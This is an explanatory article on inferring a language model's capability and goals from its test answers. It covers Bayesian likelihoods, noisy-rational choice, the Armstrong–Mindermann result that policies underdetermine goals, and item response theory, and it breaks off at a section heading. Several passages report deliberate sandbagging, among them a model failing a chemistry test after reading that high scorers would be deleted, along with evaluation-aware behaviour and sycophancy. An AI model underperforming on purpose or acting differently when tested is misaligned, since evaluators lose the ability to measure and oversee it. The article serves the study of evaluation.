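# Inferring a language model's capability and goals from its outputs on evaluation tasks

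## What is being inferred when a language model takes a test?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test these models on questions and tasks to learn how useful they are and whether they are dangerous.

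People who test a language model usually want to know what it can do and what its behaviour is aimed at. The test gives them only its answers, so to infer either one they need an assumption about how ability and aims produce answers. Teachers marking an exam, for example, assume that the pupil wanted a good mark. Without that assumption, a half-empty paper is poor evidence of what the pupil knows. The assumption is mostly safe for pupils, but it needs checking for language models.

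### The terms

An evaluation item is a question or task with a rule for marking the response. An output is what the model produces in response, such as a letter from A to D, an essay or a string of computer commands. A model's policy maps every possible situation to an output or, since most models answer with some randomness, to probabilities of outputs. Even a test with thousands of items samples the policy in only a small fraction of possible situations.

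The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat the wording of the prompt and the procedure for selecting each next piece of text as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting a vase. Better lighting may improve the inspector's results without making the inspector more skilled.

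Capability is what a model can do when it is trying and has suitable conditions. On Harding and Sharadin's more exact account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries, where "trying" means only that its output is best explained as directed at that task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items, because a single failure may come from an unlucky draw, an ambiguous question or a marking program that misread the answer. Conditions matter because a low score is compatible with both of the cases that *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes: latent capabilities, which a better prompt or an intervention inside the network can bring out, and absent ones, which the model would need further training to acquire.

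A model's objective, or goal, is what the model is best described as trying to bring about, given its behaviour. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. Researchers usually represent an objective as a reward function (economists call it a utility function), which assigns a number to each action or outcome.

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for the task. Its example is a model that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice, but the same preference does no harm if the blue pot holds $200. The model may be able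 to compare the two sums perfectly well in both cases.

The remaining term, the decision rule, is the assumed link from an objective and a capability to a policy. Examples are "always choose the best option you can identify" and "choose at random". Separating the rule from the objective keeps an evaluator from mistaking bad reasoning for bad aims. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) makes this separation by measuring irrationality as the utility lost when a model uses its actual reasoning strategy instead of that strategy's rational counterpart.

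### The likelihood

With these terms the problem fits on one line:

$$P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{capability, objective, decision rule})$$

The likelihood, written P(answers | capability, objective, decision rule), is the probability of a particular set of answers given a model's capability, objective and decision rule. In a test, the evaluator observes only the answers, and each of the other three terms is either something the evaluator is trying to infer or something the evaluator has assumed.

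Bayes' rule turns the expression round:

$$P(\text{capability, objective, decision rule} \mid \text{outputs}) \propto P(\text{outputs} \mid \text{capability, objective, decision rule}) \times P(\text{capability, objective, decision rule})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each combination was before the test. People who report test scores usually assume that the model's objective is to answer correctly and that its decision rule is to give the right answer whenever it has it, which leaves capability as the only unknown. In propensity tests, evaluators usually assume instead that the model could have made any of the available choices, and the unknown is which one it tends to make. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its teaching material that capability tests often have clear criteria of success, while propensity tests offer several valid choices that each reveal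 a different tendency.

### Three ways to score 55

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. The whole test arrives in one prompt, and beside every question stands an answer suggested by the user. Of these suggestions, 45 are wrong. The model gets 55 questions right. Here are three accounts of how that might happen:

- The model knows 40 of the answers, ignores the suggestions and guesses on the other 60 questions. One guess in four is right on average, which adds 15, and 40 + 15 = 55.
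- The model knows all 100 answers and aims for a score of 55. It answers 55 questions correctly and 45 incorrectly on purpose.
- The model knows all 100 answers but repeats whatever the user suggests. Since 55 of the suggestions are right, it scores 55.

The score is identical, and the capability behind it is 40 answers in one account and 100 in the other two.

Judging whether a model scored 55 by guessing or on purpose depends mostly on the prior, which does not come from the test. A model that guesses on 60 questions gets exactly 15 of them right, bringing its score to 55, about 12% of the time. A model that aims for 55 and controls its answers gets 55 every time, so the score is about eight times as likely under that explanation. But nobody would have proposed 55 as a target before seeing the score. If every target from 0 to 100 was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a deliberate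 55 falls to about 1%, and guessing explains the score much better. The answer changes again if the model had read that a score of 56 would have unwelcome consequences, because that makes 55 a more plausible target.

The full answer sheet is more informative than the total because it can help distinguish between explanations for the same score. If the model is repeating suggestions, all 100 answers will match them, which would not normally happen if it were guessing or aiming for 55.

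The accounts also predict different scores on the next test. The table gives the expected score on 100 new questions, assuming the model's capability and way of answering stay the same.

| The next test | Knows 40, guesses the rest | Knows 100, aims for 55 | Knows 100, repeats suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, 45 wrong suggestions | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| No suggestions | 55 | 55 | 100 |
| Every suggestion wrong | 55 | 55 | 0 |
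| Two options per question, 45 wrong suggestions | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| No reason left to aim for 55, otherwise the same set-up | 55 | 100 | 55 |

Repeating the same kind of test and averaging the total scores would never show which of the three accounts is right. Changing the right feature of the test would show this immediately, but the evaluator has to think of an account before knowing which feature to change.

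Harding and Sharadin use such changes to check whether a model is "trying". In their example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's output of 57 is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 is changed to 24, but not when "+" is changed to "plus". They also cite the language model BERT, which scored highly on standard tests of whether premises entail a conclusion, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on items written so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin concede that a purely behavioural check cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs in all conditions.

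The model that repeats suggestions raises a similar difficulty. Its objective may be to agree with the user and to be correct only when the user offers no view, or it may be to be correct throughout, with a decision rule that gives far too much weight to the user's view. Both descriptions give the same answers on every test in the table. An impossibility theorem shows that the problem is general, because without further assumptions even the complete policy does not determine the objective and the decision rule separately.

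In some experiments, language models have deliberately scored low, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a study in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. It scored lower with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning before answering that it needed to underperform. Because the experimenters put both the goal and the penalty in the prompt, the result shows that a model can underperform deliberately, but not how often models do so without such a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives a second-hand account of a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates models. OpenAI's model o3 came across a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked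 out the correct answers to a chemistry test but submitted a failing score, although it had not been instructed to preserve itself.

### The Boltzmann rule and choice precision

The three accounts use tidy decision rules. Real choices are messier, and the usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann rule, also called softmax choice or noisy rationality. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of β times the option's value:

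$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, v(b))}$$

Here v(a) is the value of option a under the objective, and the sum runs over all available options. The parameter β is the choice precision. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1.

Suppose an objective gives the right answer to a four-option question a value of 1 and each wrong answer a value of 0. With β = 1, the right answer has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72 and each wrong one has weight e⁰ = 1, so the model chooses correctly with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 3), or about 48%. This probability rises to 71% with β = 2 and 98% with β = 5.

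Setting β to about 1.3 gives a score of 55%, which adds a fourth account of the test result. In this Boltzmann account, the model has all 100 answers available, its objective is to answer correctly, and the lost marks are all noise in its choices. If the model takes the same test twice, choosing afresh each time, the Boltzmann account predicts that about 30 questions will be right both times (0.55 × 0.55 × 100). The guessing account, with 40 known answers, predicts about 44, because those 40 are right every time and lucky guesses rarely repeat. With two options per question, the Boltzmann account predicts a score of 79 and the guessing account predicts 70.

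The formula depends only on the product of β and the values. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a figure for choice precision is meaningless unless the scale of the values is fixed.

Choice precision describes how closely a model's choices follow the values of its options. It differs from sampling temperature, which is a setting in the text-generating software that flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next piece of text. Experiments are needed to determine how much changing the temperature affects choice precision.

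Many departures from ideal behaviour are not random, so describing them all with a single number, though convenient, can mislead. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi out of habit and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. A researcher who infers this person's preferences without allowing for the habit may conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who planned with similar ready-made routines, and they tried to infer the driver's rewards from the routes. The standard method, which applied the Boltzmann rule to single steps, failed where a version that allowed for the routines stayed accurate. Both versions used the Boltzmann rule but made different assumptions about what the driver was choosing between.

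### Where the approach comes from, and why evaluators need both estimates

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. The principle of revealed preference, which Cundy and Filan trace to Samuelson in 1938, holds that people's choices show what they want, provided that they choose perfectly. Psychologists who built ability tests instead assumed that the test-taker wanted the right answer, and estimated ability. From the 1960s they used item response models, which give the probability of a correct answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In computer science, Ng and Russell formalised inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It infers goals, in the form of a reward function, from observed behaviour under an assumed decision rule. Their early version implicitly treated the behaviour as optimal. A Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007,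 made it easier to substitute a rule that allows for mistakes, often the Boltzmann rule.

Ability testing assumes a fixed objective, while revealed preference and early inverse reinforcement learning assume fixed competence. Evaluators of language models often lack good grounds for either assumption. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write that developers need to know both how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how strong its propensity is to do so. The two estimates depend on each other. A poor result on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying, and a record of harmless behavior means little if the model was not yet able to cause the harm. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or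 that its aims are bad.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, treats model evaluations as integral to assessing risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code has providers consider propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, as well as capabilities. It has also become harder to defend the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP, warns that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

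There is modest evidence so far that a second estimate helps predict ordinary test results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which items a model would get right from ratings of the capabilities each item demands, and then added ratings of the propensities it demands. They tried this with twelve models on six existing benchmarks, none of them written with propensities in mind. They measured the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The added ratings raised this chance by 0.019 on benchmarks the program had not seen in training, but gave no significant gain on new items from benchmarks it had seen. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts on its own, which they leave to future work.

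## Why can the same answers fit opposite goals?

More answers from the model that repeats its user's suggestions would never show whether its goal is to agree with the user or to be correct. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that every policy is consistent with every goal, including the exact opposite of the one it seems to serve. They studied human behaviour and preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on any facts about humans, so it applies equally to language models.

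### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a decision rule, which they call a planner, as a function p. It takes in a reward function R and returns a policy π. A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The rule p covers everything that determines how a goal leads to action, including ignorance, bad reasoning and habit. Capability is therefore now part of p rather than a separate term.

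The observer in this set-up knows the whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, so they have nothing left to learn by watching. A situation can include the full history so far, such as an entire conversation.

Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a decision rule p with p(R) = π.
- For every decision rule p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

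To prove the first half, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R. The second half is true by definition, because a rule can produce π only if it returns π for some reward function. So even someone who knows the policy completely cannot exclude any reward function, only the rules that could not have produced the policy under any reward.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose there are m candidate reward functions and n possible policies, and the observer finds all nᵐ mappings from reward functions to policies equally plausible. For any reward function, 1/n of these mappings send it to the policy the observer saw. That policy therefore has likelihood 1/n under every goal, so seeing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about goals.

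Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are optimal, and this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Others disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments the observer sees, because the policy already includes the behaviour in all of them.

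### Five accounts of one answer sheet

The rule in the proof looks contrived, so it helps to compare it with alternative rules. Suppose a model answers four questions, and the user has suggested an answer to one of them.

| Question | Right answer | User's suggestion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | B |
| 2 | D | none | D |
| 3 | A | C | C |
| 4 | C | none | C |

Most people would conclude that the model wants to be correct and gives way to the user. Here are that account, its reversal, and the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

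| Account | Reward function | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1 for the right answer, 0 for the others | Follow any suggestion; otherwise choose the highest reward |
| Natural, reversed | −1 for the right answer, 0 for the others | Follow any suggestion; otherwise choose the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for every answer | Answer B, D, C, C whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for the answer the model gave, 0 for the others | Choose the highest reward |
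| Anti-greedy | −1 for the answer the model gave, 0 for the others | Choose the lowest reward |

All five produce B, D, C, C. On question 3, for instance, the greedy account gives C a reward of 1 and picks the highest, while the anti-greedy account gives C a reward of −1 and picks the lowest. The reversals work because of how Armstrong and Mindermann define a negated rule. The rule −p treats every reward function as if its sign were flipped, so −p(R) = p(−R). Handing the negated rule a negated reward cancels both changes:

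$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The accounts differ on which answers were mistakes. On the natural account, the only mistake is the answer to question 3. On the reversed version, that answer is the only success, because the model wanted wrong answers and got one by following bad advice. The greedy and indifferent accounts contain no mistakes, and on the anti-greedy account the model made the worst available choice four times in a row.

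With only four answers, the degenerate accounts also don't predict the answer to a fifth question. To extend them, someone has to add the model's answer to each new question by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the greedy reward function can refer to all of it.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

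Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Theorem 1 remains a problem even if the observer favours simple hypotheses. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a principle known as Occam's razor. This preference normally resolves problems like the one in Theorem 1, because it lets the observer reject accounts that seem contrived, as the degenerate ones do.

They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then argue as follows.

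1. Any pair that fits the policy can be turned into the policy by a short extra piece of program, which applies p to R. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. The policy can in turn be made into each degenerate pair by a short piece of program. For the greedy pair, the program needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a rule that searches for the highest reward.
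3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

In symbols, with c for the combined length of the extra pieces:

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le \min_{p(R)=\pi} K(p, R) + c$$

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, every degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

A program can turn the natural account into the reversed one by inserting two minus signs. Inserting them again restores the original, so the lengths of the two accounts differ by at most c. In an ordinary programming language, "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" take about the same number of characters. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to believe that a model with a perfect score has the goal of answering correctly, rather than the goal of answering incorrectly and a rule of always choosing the option that serves its goal worst.

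These results depend on the choice of programming language. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could use the single character "0" for the natural account and require a billion characters for every rival. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "c-reasonable" languages, in which none of the conversions above adds more than c to the length of a pair. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

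Other measures of simplicity fare no better in their analysis. A penalty on running time doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs no slower than the policy itself, though it seems to count against the greedy pair, which has to run the whole policy once for every available option. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the indifferent pair, and requiring a simple rule still allows the greedy one. Requiring the rule and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a patchwork that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest can still meet that requirement.

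The argument still has a gap, because a pair within c of the simplest may not be the simplest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's plausibility, so a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. To conclude that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the natural pair to be much more complex than the simplest one. They conjecture that it is, and give informal reasons. A natural account of a person has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, across cultures and even with themselves when the questions come in a different order. An account that settles such disputes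 seems to contain information that the behaviour alone does not.

This support is weaker than the proofs, because the natural pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If an agent really works by computing values and then choosing among them, the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour may contain those same two parts, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Whether a language model works like that is an empirical question. But the reversal does not depend on the conjecture. Simplicity can favour the original goal or its opposite by only a few bits, depending on the programming language chosen, and no later observation can correct a wrong choice between them.

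### What a wrong goal could cost

Inferring the wrong goal matters most when somebody acts on the inference, for instance by building a second system to pursue the inferred goal. The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy followed, both measured under the true reward function.

Take any reward function R. Let M be the value of the best policy under it, m the value of the worst, and v the value of the policy that the second system follows. Its regret is M − v. If the true reward function is −R, the same policy is worth −v and the best available is worth −m, so the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the half-maximal regret bound:

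$$\max_{R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R}\ \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever plan the second system chooses, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible regret under some goal that fits the evidence. If outcomes range from 0 to 100, a plan worth 70 under one goal is worth 30 under the opposite goal, so its regret is 30 under the first and 70 under the second. A plan worth 50 has a regret of 50 under both, and no plan has a lower maximum regret.

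The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive false reward signals. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell which reading is false, the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case with two states, where the true goal is to be in one of them and the agent does not know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value under either goal.

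These are worst cases over every conceivable goal, so they don't show how likely a reversed goal is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They take it as a reason to specify exactly how the two are connected.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

Armstrong and Mindermann similarly conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about the goal or the decision rule that observation alone cannot supply. People routinely agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But observers have to choose these assumptions carefully, as the answer sheet shows.

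Assuming that a model chooses well by the standard of its own goal rules out the anti-greedy and reversed accounts. It does not rule out the greedy and indifferent accounts, and it ranks them above the natural account because they contain no mistakes, whereas the natural account contains one. A second assumption could exclude goals that amount to a list of the model's own answers. The evaluator must then still choose between a model that wants to be correct but trusts the user too much and a model that wants to agree with the user and otherwise to be correct. Assuming good choices favours the second description, even if the first is true. Assuming an exact decision rule, such as the Boltzmann rule, narrows the possible rewards further but introduces errors when the model follows a different rule.

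Another reply is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens can beat her, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls. Alice may want the money, having worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same, but the two algorithms are different:

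- The money-seeking algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half.
- The flattering algorithm estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

Anyone who could read the algorithm would know which Alice it was, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. This condition is hard to meet with language models, because developers write the training procedure, but the resulting computation is a large array of unlabelled numbers.

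Knowing how a model was trained helps in a more limited way. If training rewarded correct answers, policies that give correct answers become more plausible. But a training signal that depends only on outputs cannot favour one decomposition of a policy into capability and goals over another, because the same outputs earn the same reward. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as which internal mechanisms training tends to build. Training can also leave a model with a goal that matches the intended one only in the training situations. Such a model's policy differs from the intended one, and tests in new situations can expose the difference.

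### Learning the decision rule from known goals

A more practical proposal is to learn the agent's decision rule from tasks where its goal is already known, then use that rule to infer its goals on other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Like Cundy and Filan, they were concerned that people's errors are often systematic rather than random.

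Known goals alone are not enough. If an agent follows policy π₁ on a task with known reward R₁, the observer learns that p(R₁) = π₁ but nothing about what the planning rule p does with any other reward. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume that the agent plans in the same way on similar tasks, and they use a learning method that favours simple rules. When no goals are known, they instead assume that the agent is close to optimal. They first train the rule to imitate an optimal agent, then adjust the rule and the rewards together.

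Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of agent. One was optimal, and three were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other two were prone to temptation by nearby rewards, but only one of them foresaw this weakness. Each type also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule, for a total of twelve agents. For the known-goal method, Shah and colleagues learned the agent's decision rule from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

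Two scores measure the results. The first is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner collects when it aims for the inferred reward. The second is how often the inferred rule and reward together predict the agent's next move after the grid's walls change.

| Source of the decision rule | Reward collected, average of 12 agents | Reward collected, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
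|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the reward, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the reward, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the rule beat both standard assumptions on average, but the first five methods represent the rule with a neural network, which only approximates good planning. For the optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the rule learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning, but their figures show that this depends on the agent. For the agent that was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise, the exact planner recovered 8.7%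 because it assumed no noise, while the rule learned from known goals recovered 91.4%.

The method is harder to apply to language models than the simulation suggests. Shah and colleagues knew the goals because they had set them. An evaluator knows what instruction a model received but not necessarily its goal, as an OpenAI model showed when it deliberately failed a chemistry test. The method also assumes one rule for all tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption even for people, who may have separate habits for different kinds of task. Experiments that try to recover language models' objectives need similar assumptions.

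### Naming a goal and predicting behaviour

The last two rows of the table show that predicting an agent's moves well is weak evidence that an evaluator has named the right goal. With no near-optimal start, the program found rules and rewards that together predicted the agent's moves better than any other method, but the rewards were nearly worthless on their own for all twelve types of agent. For the optimal agent, the exact planner found an excellent reward but predicted only about a quarter of the moves. Many squares offer several equally good moves, which limits every method's accuracy.

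Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only the naming. Their observer has the whole policy and can predict everything. A reversed account does no harm as long as its two halves stay together, because it forecasts the same answers as the natural one. The trouble starts when somebody takes the goal out of one account and joins it to a different rule. Evaluators do this whenever they ask how a more capable successor with the same goal would behave. Suppose that the model behind the four-question sheet improved until it always chose the option with the highest reward:

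| Account | Answers now | Answers after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | B, D, C, C | B, D, A, C: all right |
| Natural, reversed | B, D, C, C | A wrong answer to every question |
| Indifferent | B, D, C, C | Anything |
| Greedy | B, D, C, C | B, D, C, C |
| Anti-greedy | B, D, C, C | Anything except its present answer to each question |

Real evaluators also lack the whole policy. They see behaviour in some situations and want to predict it in others, and a hypothesis about the goal is one way to get from the first to the second. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far it can take them. They make generous assumptions:

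- The system behaves as if a model of cause and effect in the world guided it.
- In the environment where people have observed it, the system's beliefs about the effects of each decision are accurate. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own world model.
- The observer can see that utility, along with the decisions and their circumstances.

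So the observer knows the goal and the decision rule, but not what the system believes about situations that nobody has yet observed. The world-model assumption has some independent support. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to produce as many good outcomes as possible. Patients fall into five equally common types, which the observer cannot see. Their blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1.

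| Patient type | Blood pressure | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad | good |
| 2 | 0 | bad | good |
| 3 | 0 | good | bad |
| 4 | 1 | good | good |
| 5 | 0 | bad | bad |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a system choosing between them prefers treatment 1. Hospitals then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everybody's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree with every observation so far. In the first, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would choose different treatments depending on which model it had learned, and that cannot be determined from its past behaviour.

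The observer can still set limits. Two types in five already have blood pressure at level 1, and the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 works for both types, so its success rate in the new setting is at least 40%. Treatment 0 works for only one of them, so even if it worked for everyone else its rate would be at most 80%. The system's preference for treatment 1, measured as the difference between the two expected success rates, is therefore at least −0.4:

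$$\Delta_{\min} = P_1(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) - \big[P_0(Z{=}1, Y{=}1) + P_0(Z{=}0)\big] = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

Here Z is blood pressure, Y = 1 is a good outcome and the subscript is the treatment. The same reasoning puts the upper limit at 0.8. Without any observations the range would be −1 to 1, so the evidence narrows it but doesn't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is exact when the change fixes a variable at a known value, as it does here. An observer can rule out a decision if the lower limit for some alternative to it is above zero. Otherwise, some world model fits the evidence and makes the decision at least as good as the alternatives.

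The limits tighten when the new environment resembles the old one. Suppose 95% of patients had already been at level 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 50%. The lower limit would be 0.76 − (0.475 + 0.05), or about 0.24, and the observer could be sure the system would not choose treatment 0. Observing the system in several environments can also tighten the limits. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, no record of its behaviour would let the observer rule out any decision.

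Some of a system's beliefs cannot be determined from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the system's point of view, if the system expects the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. The system's behaviour is always compatible both with believing that the decision is perfectly fair and with believing that it is very far from fair. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. In the medical example, the share of patients whom the system believes it harms by choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between 0 and 40%.

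Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lower limit for treatment 1 over treatment 0 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. They also consider a system that has learned a stand-in for the intended goal, such as its own notion of health instead of the measured outcome. If the stand-in counts at least 90% of the measured good outcomes as good, the lower limit is −0.64. If nothing is known about how the stand-in relates to the measured outcome, the limit returns to −1, and the observer can no longer rule out any choice in the new environment.

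## How well can ability be estimated if the model is trying?

Even if a model is trying to give the answers that earn marks, an evaluator still has to work out how capable it is, because a capable model sometimes makes mistakes and a weak one sometimes guesses correctly. Exam designers have dealt with this problem in human candidates for about a century, and most measures of language models are based partly on their solutions, often without acknowledgement.

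### Average score or underlying trait

Most published results treat capability as an average, so a model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has a capability of 70% on that benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that every evaluation should state its theory of capability, trace this practice to classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century. It writes a score as

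$$\phi = \theta + \varepsilon$$

φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to θ. Every question counts equally. Repeating the test brings the average observed score closer to the true score.

Item response models treat ability as a hidden trait that produces the answers. A common form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

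Now θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. For a model with an ability of 1, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Difficulty of the question | Slope 1 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% |

The two theories can give different results for the same answers. Suppose a test has twenty questions, all of difficulty 0, and ten have a slope of 2 while the other ten have a slope of 0.5. Model A gets only the first ten right, and model B gets only the other ten right. Both average 50%, but the best-fitting ability is about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B, because questions with a slope of 2 separate strong models from weak ones more sharply and so carry four times the weight. Whether that weighting is appropriate depends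 on the purpose of the test, and the plain average may be the better summary if the low-slope questions measure a second skill that users care about. If all the slopes are equal, the difference disappears, and any two models that get the same number of the same questions right receive the same ability estimate.

Jo and Wilson compared the theories on real answers from seven small open models. The eight tasks included picking the sarcastic sentence out of two and saying whether any of five words belonged to a category. Averages and item response estimates mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task than on the category task, despite equal accuracy, because the category questions were harder.

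The choice of theory mattered more when they split capability into separate skills. The language models did badly at recommending films, and one skill model could attribute this only to weak social reasoning. Another included world knowledge as an extra skill and attributed much of the failure to that, so it gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. Those answers don't determine which list of skills is right.

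Both theories also treat errors as random, but some of a language model's error comes from how the questions are worded. When Jo and Wilson reworded each question in twenty different ways, a model's accuracy on a task changed by up to 15 percentage points from its result on the original wording, rising for some models and falling for others. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the rewordings. Adding more questions in the same style doesn't average this error out, because the same people usually write all of a benchmark's questions.

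### The slope as choice precision

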